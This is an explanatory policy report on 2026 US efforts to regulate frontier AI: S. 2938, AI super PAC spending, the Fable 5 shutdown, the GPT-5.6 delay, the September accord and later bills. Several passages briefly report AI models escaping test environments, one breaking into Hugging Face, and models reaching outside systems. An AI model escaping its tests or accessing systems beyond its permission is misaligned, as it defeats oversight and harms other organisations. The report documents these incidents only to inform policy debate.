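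*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action millions of dollars on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition may have made little practical difference, because the group could use Anthropic's money for policy work and spend more of its other funds on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network.

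The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had coauthored the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, nearly all of its spending against candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, though Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies about $13 million. Leading the Future showed that writing an AI law could draw millions of dollars in spending against a politician. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

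The networks' advertising often avoided AI. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found both ads among more than 300 online video campaigns. A candidate who wins with such ads owes the network a favor without having a mandate from voters on AI.

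By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it put roughly $5 million into supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, so Public First overstated its own side's success when it described the election results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

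Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies and their leaders at more than $180 million before the election, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. The election results make the industry look less powerful than that, but its influence doesn't depend only on winning. CNBC (2026) reported in July that the companies expected their spending to help shape the first national AI law, and a member of Congress who saw what happened to Bores might avoid the subject.

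### What voters objected to

Voters objected most clearly to data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed building one in their local area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

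Gallup asked about building data centers nearby, so its poll is poor evidence of support for S. 2938. Someone who opposes a data center because it would raise electricity bills may have no opinion on whether the Energy Department should test models for scheming. Someone who likes the jobs a data center brings may still want strict tests.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout", and also mentioned fears about jobs and human survival. Politicians could respond more easily to the complaint about data centers than to the others. In mid-September, House leaders planned a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to protect households from higher energy costs caused by data centers. A member could vote for it and tell angry constituents that Congress was acting on AI without taking a position on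 testing.

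## Did the executive branch do what the bill would have required?

In September 2026, Hawley said the Trump administration was already doing some of this testing informally, which was about half right. Officials had by then examined leading models before release. They had also forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a launch. S. 2938 would not expressly authorize the Energy Secretary to do either. But the officials focused on hacking and published very little, and a president could end most of these measures without Congress.

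### The June executive order

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-making agency, would decide which models did well enough on the tests to count as covered.

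Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public release might come weeks after the partners get access.

In some respects this is a better way to choose models than the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938. A small model that was very good at hacking could qualify however little computation its training took, and the NSA could change its threshold without asking Congress. But that threshold is classified, so developers can't look it up. The tests also measure only hacking, so a model that deceived its developers or helped someone make a biological weapon could fall outside the program if it was bad at hacking.

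Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made that system compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, was more concerned about how much the order left to officials' discretion, outside the usual rulemaking process.

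### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On June 12, it sent Anthropic a letter ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

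The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government published neither its order nor its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

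Anthropic said the US government, the British government's AI testers and several private organizations had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before launch. That cooperation didn't protect the company from a shutdown. Joining the Energy Department's program under S. 2938 wouldn't have protected it either, because the bill, unlike the FRONTIER Act, puts no limits on other federal powers over AI models.

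The order's legal basis was also unpublished, but it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for particular exports immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often uses such letters to control chip exports to China, but had never issued one this broad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff.

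It is less clear that a foreign customer who sends questions to a model on Anthropic's servers has received any controlled technology, because the model's weights never leave those servers. Rozenshtein thinks the rules might cover some dangerous answers, such as information needed to develop hacking tools, but the department would still have to justify banning all the harmless ones. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law went that far.

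An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether access to a model could count as an export because a foreigner might use the model's answers to train a copy. Export rules restrict sharing technology with foreigners in the United States, but they exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The essay argues that the mere possibility of copying a model shouldn't count for more than the possibility of reconstructing code. This seems a good argument, although no court ruled on it before the dispute ended.

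Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 and that the company restored access the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. He also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop.

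### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave access to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

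OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company didn't want this process to become "the long-term default" but thought cooperation was the best route to a wide release. The administration cleared that release by July 8, so the request delayed it by about 12 days.

The following week, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun choosing which companies and agencies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases, but this is hard to reconcile with what Lutnick had written about Fable 5.

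GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of the model that officials cleared in July, was one of two models that broke into Hugging Face that month. The models escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests, so controlling which customers could use GPT-5.6 was unlikely to prevent the break-in.

### The September accord

The administration turned to the companies' internal controls on September 29, when Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft is not listed, although it agreed in May to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examine early versions of its models.

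Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from getting into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team, and then an independent outside auditor, should check that these controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord covers some things that S. 2938 does not. It applies to systems still in training, and companies are expected to fix the problems their auditors find, whereas under the bill a developer could ignore the Energy Department's recommendations. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems, so the clause about unintended access addressed a real problem. But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026)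 described the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, according to Mascellino. That could give them a lot of influence over the standards their own auditors apply. They accepted that writing the accord's measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them in the meantime.

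### The measures compared with S. 2938

| | S. 2938 | June order | Export controls | GPT-5.6 request | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Executive order | Probably the 2018 export law | None given | None; a pledge |
| Who must take part | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Nobody | Anthropic | Nobody, formally | Nobody; six companies signed |
| What is tested, and by whom | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization and other harms, by the Energy Department | Hacking ability, by security agencies led by the NSA | Fable 5's safeguards, reportedly by Amazon | Not disclosed | Companies' controls, by internal teams and outside auditors |
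| Power to stop a release | No express power | No | Yes | In practice, a delay | No |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | None | Fines and prison under export law | None stated | None |
| Publication of results | Not required | Tests classified, framework unpublished | Order and evidence unpublished | None | Not required; auditors report to the board |
| Reports to Congress | A plan within 360 days, then yearly updates | Not required | None announced | None announced | Not required |
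| How easily a president could end it | Would need Congress to repeal it | By signing another order | By having Commerce withdraw the letter | By dropping the request | By abandoning it; companies could too |

Hawley's case was strongest on two rows of this table, reports to Congress and durability. He told Roll Call he wanted a law "so we know that it's going to be done going forward". That worry was reasonable, since Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirements on his first day back in office. But a president who disliked S. 2938 could greatly weaken it without repealing it, because an unsympathetic Energy Secretary could offer a few easy tests, ask developers for almost nothing, and send Congress a thin report.

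### The Energy Department's small part

The Energy Department already led government testing of frontier models for nuclear risks and belonged to the national-security testing group that CAISI ran. But in the June order, Trump gave the main jobs to the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, and told them to consult the Commerce Department. He did not name Energy, though he told those agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate". GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that CAISI would lead the evaluations under the companies' voluntary agreements.

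The department's most prominent work with AI companies focused on using AI for research. E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* describes a meeting where Energy Secretary Chris Wright and other officials discussed the Genesis Mission with 24 technology companies. The mission, which aims to speed up science with AI and government data, could give the department useful experience with new models, but it isn't a testing program. Nothing the administration announced gave the department S. 2938's broad task of investigating scheming, loss of control and threats to infrastructure together.

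### Licensing without a law

By the end of June, some observers thought the administration had created the licensing system that Trump had disclaimed. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued this in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of such a system, because officials had acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that all software has flaws that need patching, and asked whether the government could now shut down an AI company's model whenever someone reported a flaw in it.

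Adam Conner makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step amounted to licensing, but says officials had set secret standards, influenced who got early access, decided when OpenAI could release its model widely, and shown what might happen to a company that refused. He warns that a president could give early access to one political party's committee and deny it to the other's, or hold back a company's model to help its competitor.

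Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but the secrecy would make such favoritism hard to detect. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says that by October outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether companies that joined could share models with foreign governments. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

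The pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic can fairly be called "licensing," except that an applicant for a license can usually find out the requirements and appeal a refusal. No law required OpenAI to wait for approval, and no published rule set out how to get it. Opponents of S. 2938 had called the bill a federal veto point, but the administration came much closer to having a veto without the bill.

### The case for executive discretion

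Officials can act much faster than Congress. Commerce stopped access to Fable 5 with one letter and lifted the order 18 days later, when it was satisfied. The NSA can adjust its tests as models improve. Some secrecy also makes sense, because publishing the test questions would let developers train models to pass them. Trump took the argument for discretion further in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

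Speed helps only if officials have a measured response available. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that without a standard evaluation process or proportionate remedies, the government relies on blunt tools such as emergency export controls. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process, which S. 2938 wouldn't provide.

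As a compromise, the Atlantic Council proposes that Commerce be allowed to restrict a model only after CAISI makes a written finding against it. Congress's commerce and intelligence committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The time limit would not have changed Anthropic's case, since the controls lasted only 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because the committees would have seen the government's evidence by June 14 and Anthropic could have contested it.

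However, the Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to a ban. This is a serious weakness in a voluntary system, because the companies with the most worrying models have the most reason not to take part. S. 2938 would largely remove that choice by making cooperation compulsory.

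## Why had none of these bills become law by December 2026?

Hawley and Blumenthal needed a new law to make testing compulsory, but their bill, S. 2938, never came close to passing. Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it that day to the Commerce Committee, which did not act on it.

### How far each bill got

In May 2026, the tracker PRIA listed no recorded votes on S. 2938, and in June, Legisletter's page *S. 2938* still showed the referral as the bill's latest action. In late September, Cruz ruled out any committee action on AI safety before the November election, so the bill went at least 13 months without a markup. The closest it came to a hearing was on September 30, when Blumenthal promoted it at Hawley's Homeland Security subcommittee, which had no power over the bill.

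Marsha Blackburn, who chaired a Commerce Committee subcommittee, joined S. 2938 as a cosponsor on March 19, 2026. By June, she was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have done so. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on Coyle's blog Chemical Facility Security News, suggested that her influence might get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it.

If Blackburn and all 13 Democrats on the committee had voted to advance the bill and the other 14 Republicans had voted no, the motion would have failed in a 14–14 tie. Hawley and Blumenthal therefore needed a second Republican on the committee, and they needed Cruz to hold the vote.

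The other bills did little better.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Referred to Senate Commerce, September 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley and Coons; Obernolte and Lieu | Referred to committees in both chambers, May 2025; Grassley and Coons offered similar text as a defense-bill amendment in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
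| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Referred to two House committees, July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Rand Paul blocked a request to pass it, September 16, 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner, Schatz | Cruz blocked a request to pass it, September 29, 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Introduced in the Senate by October 1, 2026 |
| Catastrophic-risk bill | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Still under negotiation, with no agreed text, in late September 2026 |

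### September 2026

Pressure on Congress to act peaked in September 2026. In the second week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had resigned partly because people building AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed their fears. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and AI-related stocks fell worldwide on September 14.

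Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were already negotiating their bill. By September 11, Gold (2026) had reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that there were disputes over how far the bill should go. Gold still considered the talks the most likely route to a law that year.

On September 14, Trump rejected the warnings and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted rules that would drive them into bankruptcy, and said the government already had enough power over the companies. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, took these remarks to suggest that Trump wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI, and thought the Senate proposal was unlikely to become law even if Congress passed it.

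Johnson was almost as firm. He told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and two days later he said the companies could police themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, according to Roll Call. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, which is a good reason for it to ask for a law that would slow them all.

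The House was about to leave for a recess of roughly six weeks, until after the election. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. They acknowledged that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, and Democrats themselves were divided on the question. Johnson gave no sign that the House would act before it left.

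Thune was more open to a law than Trump or Johnson. On September 14 he told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race. The next day he called his bill with Klobuchar the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction" with everything else going on.

Hawley and Blumenthal's letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938 became public on September 15. "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," they wrote, according to Solender. The same day, Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said no AI proposal was ready for a floor vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

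McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but saw no quick way for them to do it. According to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Kennedy said before trying to pass his emergency-button bill on September 16 that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too. He thought his own bill was the only realistic option in the near term, partly because companies, not the government, would control the button. Paul blocked the bill that day by objecting to it.

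The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. He added that he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to go around the talks that day. He asked the Senate to pass, by unanimous consent, a bill that didn't yet have a number. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers of frontier models would have to:

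- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release
- put safety plans in place
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security

Warner said he had "pared down" the bill as far as possible, and that every senator he had spoken to in either party thought Congress needed to act. Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said a federal standard had to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and that Congress shouldn't legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

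The objection about haste was fair, because no committee had examined Warner's text. It had also been fair when Paul raised it about Kennedy's bill. The complaint about a closed process was weaker, because Cruz had spent weeks negotiating a bill that the public couldn't read. Warner can hardly have expected his request to succeed, but it made Cruz explain in public what he wanted in a bill.

Johnson spent part of the same day at the White House, where Trump was hosting technology executives. Afterward he promised "steady hands at the wheel" and more deliberation but did not commit to any bill. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he said it was "because they're outstanding people."

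Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who cosponsored Warner's bill, wanted senators to return before the election if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise to take up AI in the lame-duck session. In late November, Lieu still hoped to pass his kill-switch bill during that session.

### Thune's bill and control of the agenda

The simplest explanation for the failure of S. 2938 is that its committee chair never scheduled a markup. Johnson had similar power over the House bills and thought the companies could regulate themselves. But control of the agenda doesn't explain everything, because the bill that Thune and Cruz were writing with Klobuchar also failed to advance, even though the two of them had that control in the Senate.

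Cruz could have called a markup on that bill, and Thune could have given it time on the floor. Thune and Klobuchar got a similar bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call. The earlier bill never became law, although Democrats controlled the Senate and Joe Biden was president. So an AI bill can fail without Trump's opposition, and clearing a committee may not be enough.

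The new bill stalled at an earlier stage because the negotiators hadn't agreed on what it should require. They evidently had trouble deciding how much to trust the officials who would enforce it. Rozen reported on September 14 that they were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. When Cruz objected to Warner's bill two weeks later, one of his main complaints was that it gave the Commerce Department too much power.

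Cruz and Thune could block almost any AI bill by themselves, but they needed Democratic votes to pass one of their own. Republicans have a majority on the Commerce Committee, so Cruz could perhaps have advanced a bill without any Democrats. It would still have needed Democratic votes on the floor, and more of them if Republicans like Paul opposed it.

### The president's opposition

Trump's statements more plausibly explain Thune's lack of urgency. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 Senate votes if every senator voted, so all 47 Democrats and independents would need 20 Republicans to join them. Thune had little reason to spend a week of floor time on a bill that might require more than a third of Senate Republicans to defy the president.

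Republicans did not simply follow Trump, though. Thune defended guardrails on the same day that Trump called the danger a hoax, and Cruz was still trying to negotiate a compromise two weeks later. Trump had also left himself room to support legislation, because the September accord said it might eventually make sense to turn the companies' commitments into law. His opposition probably made a compromise less valuable without ending efforts to reach one.

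The Take It Down Act, another bill by Cruz and Klobuchar, offers a rough comparison. It deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated fakes. They introduced it in January 2025, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February, and Trump, who had publicly supported it, signed it in May. The same two senators, working under the same Senate rules, therefore got a law partly about AI enacted in four months. But almost nobody wanted to defend the conduct it banned, and it didn't require Congress to decide who should control frontier models. The Senate could act quickly with Trump's support, though this comparison can't show how much his support mattered.

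### The race with China

Fear of losing to China should hurt the bills most likely to delay new models. Warner's bill could delay them because it would require companies to give the board 45 days of access before release, which is a quarter to half of DeepSeek's estimate of the American lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because companies could give the board access while they finished their own tests. S. 2938 could also delay releases, because its tests have no deadline.

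But the whistleblower bill wouldn't delay any release, and it had made no progress in committee either. The administration had also accepted delays that it chose itself, as with GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. China was a reason to oppose strict rules, but Republicans who raised it were also more comfortable with Trump choosing delays than with Congress requiring them.

### The dispute over state laws

Preemption probably did more than China to hold up the Senate talks. Cruz wanted a federal law that would deal with the patchwork of state laws. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She wasn't in the talks in mid-September, but her position mattered because the bill would have to go through the committee and win Democratic votes on the floor.

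Safety and consumer groups took a harder line than Cantwell. On September 16, groups including ARI sent Senate leaders a letter saying that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026). Their minimum demand was binding federal standards that states could add to with their own rules. That would give Cruz little in return, because a company could still face different requirements in California and New York after Congress acted.

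S. 2938 and the whistleblower bill both left state laws alone, and neither got a markup, which suggests that disputes over preempting those laws were not the main obstacle. Cruz counted the lack of preemption against Warner's bill, but a sponsor who included it risked losing Democrats and safety groups. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause was an attempt at a compromise, but there was no vote to show whether it had worked.

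### Sixty votes and a short calendar

The short congressional schedule made any deal harder. As of September 11, the House had only one week in session scheduled before the November 3 election and the Senate had about three, according to Rozen. A single contested bill could have taken up much of that time.

That explains why a bill first drafted in September didn't pass in October, but not why S. 2938 didn't pass, since it had already been waiting for 50 weeks when its sponsors asked for a vote. The 60-vote rule also doesn't explain why the House didn't act, because a simple majority there can pass a bill if House leaders want one.

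Congress can also move quickly when enough members agree. Solender points out that the 117th Congress (2021–2022) passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure and semiconductors and the first major gun safety law in decades. Congress passed the gun law about a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, even though the Senate had the same 60-vote rule. But the AI bills lacked the presidential support that the gun bill had, because the president said the danger from AI was invented.

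None of the bills in the table faced a vote to end debate, so the 60-vote rule affected them mainly by shaping what senators expected. Cruz wouldn't hold a markup without bipartisan agreement, presumably because a party-line bill would have failed on the floor. The lame-duck session gave the negotiators more time, but Democrats may have had less reason to settle in December because they could expect better terms in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the midterm results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

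### Divisions among the bills' supporters

Democrats had several plans at once. Klobuchar was negotiating with Republican leaders while Warner and Schatz promoted a safety board. On the same day in October, Cantwell announced her own framework for catastrophic risks and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, although many Democrats disliked the preemption in her June draft.

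The safety groups agreed on more than these competing plans suggest. Signatories to the September letter, including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, agreed that the government should set mandatory safety standards and that companies should have to undergo independent audits. By then the groups were asking for more than Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed, since S. 2938 sets no safety standard that AI systems must meet.

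Disagreement among Democrats helps explain the trouble in the Senate talks, but not the lack of action on bills that Republican leaders never took up. A single Democratic plan might have helped Klobuchar bargain, but Democrats still couldn't have scheduled a vote on it. Republicans also disagreed with one another. Hawley wanted mandatory testing, Kennedy wanted an off switch that companies controlled, and Tillis suggested that the industry develop some form of certification.

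### Industry money

Political spending by AI investors seems to explain only part of Congress's inaction. Some investors spent heavily to elect candidates who favored light regulation, and Congress gave the industry's opponents very little. But Congress also failed to pass the national preemption law that Leading the Future's donors wanted, and the Senate had rejected the 2025 moratorium almost unanimously.

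Not all of the companies wanted to stop Congress from legislating. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee talks. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the executives' warnings had met "political intransigence" in Washington. Such public statements don't rule out private pressure, because executives can support a law in general and still fight the particular duties it would put on them.

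Political spending could have hindered the bills by making members afraid to lead on the issue, especially after the campaign against Alex Bores. This is hard to test without votes, because a member who avoids a bill for fear of an ad campaign looks the same as one who is busy with something else. But fear is a weak explanation for Thune and Cruz, who were already publicly trying to write a bill.

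### Executive action as a substitute

Republicans could point to federal testing and the September accord when reporters asked what the government was doing. Johnson did so on September 29, when he answered a question about legislation by praising the companies' statement of principles and its promise of internal and external reviews. Schatz responded to this sort of argument on the Senate floor, asking whether companies heading toward "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

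The accord came too late to explain the Senate standstill, which Everett and Gold had reported that morning. The earlier measures could have contributed more to it, but they had also made some people more eager for a law. Hawley wanted to make the administration's informal testing permanent, and on the day of the accord he argued in The Washington Post for mandatory testing before release on national-security grounds. By October, after its June shutdown, Anthropic was circulating a bill to limit such orders.

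## What did the bills written after the November 2026 election keep and change?

Democrats gained seats in the election on November 3, 2026, and even took a Senate seat from the Republicans in South Carolina. One analysis of the election's effect on AI policy called it a blue wave. The gains matter because the majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs and has the most say over what gets a vote. If Democrats have a majority in the Senate that meets on January 3, 2027, Maria Cantwell would probably replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. A Democratic majority in the House would take control of the agenda from Mike Johnson.

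Democrats still couldn't pass an AI law alone, because they would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029.

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some Democrats were more worried before the election about the lame-duck session, when they feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing. The possible bills were the FRONTIER Act and one that Thune was negotiating with Klobuchar, both of which had Democratic coauthors. By early December neither had passed, and members of Congress had published stronger proposals.

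### Three new texts

Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act on November 19. They released a discussion draft on December 2, according to a copy of Beyer's announcement from Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a package of AI safety bills. Lori Trahan had also revised her FRONTIER Act.

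*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes SAFE and MONITOR as the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. It finds that all three texts have a similar structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models.

| | S. 2938 | SAFE draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
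|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Hawley, Blumenthal | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Agency | Energy Department | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator |
| Evaluations | Run by the Energy Department | Set up by the regulator, with outside checks on companies | Set up by the regulator | Set up by the regulator |
| Power to block a model | No express power | Yes, for a serious and immediate danger | Yes; every covered model needs approval before release | Yes |
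| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Republican support | Hawley and Blackburn | Maloy | Introduced by a Democrat | Three Republicans sponsored the July version |

The SAFE sponsors also want companies to have safety frameworks and report incidents, neither of which S. 2938 requires. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She listed threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security but didn't mention jobs, which Hawley and Blumenthal had stressed a year earlier.

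### From the Energy Department to Commerce

Commerce has an advantage because it already houses CAISI and the specialists who test models for loss of control and scheming. Trahan had also argued in September that the public could see more of what a civilian department did. But Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 with a letter it never published, so moving the work there would not make it open unless the law required publication.

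A new regulator in the Commerce Department would still need classified facilities and nuclear specialists to test for some kinds of weaponization, and would probably have to borrow them from the Energy Department.

Cruz blocked Mark Warner's safety board in September, saying it would give Commerce too much power, and he is likely to object to all three bills for the same reason. The SAFE sponsors promise "due process" alongside government oversight, perhaps partly in answer to him. How well that answers him depends on how soon a company could get a judge to review an order.

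### From taking part to needing permission

S. 2938 would let a company release a model that testers had found dangerous, as long as the company had cooperated with them. The SAFE draft would let the government use its emergency authority to stop such a model if it judged the danger serious and immediate. The MONITOR Act would require the company to wait for approval, which a regulator could presumably refuse.

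SAFE and MONITOR differ most when the regulator does nothing. An emergency power has no effect until an official uses it, so an overworked or timid regulator would let dangerous models through, whereas under a license requirement the same regulator would delay harmless ones. Based on Epoch AI's projection for models above 10^26 operations, a licensing system with that threshold would have to decide on about 57 new models a year from 2027 to 2030, or just over one a week. CAISI's current budget of about $15 million would cover little of that work.

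Opponents will say that licensing slows American companies and lets officials favor the ones they like. Delay is a serious concern if the regulator has no deadline. Favoritism was already possible in late 2026 without a licensing law, since OpenAI had waited for officials to clear GPT-5.6 under the Trump administration's informal approach. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalizing that approach. A statute could at least give companies published criteria and a right to appeal. But a licensing law would stay until Congress repealed it, whereas the next president could drop an informal practice in a day.

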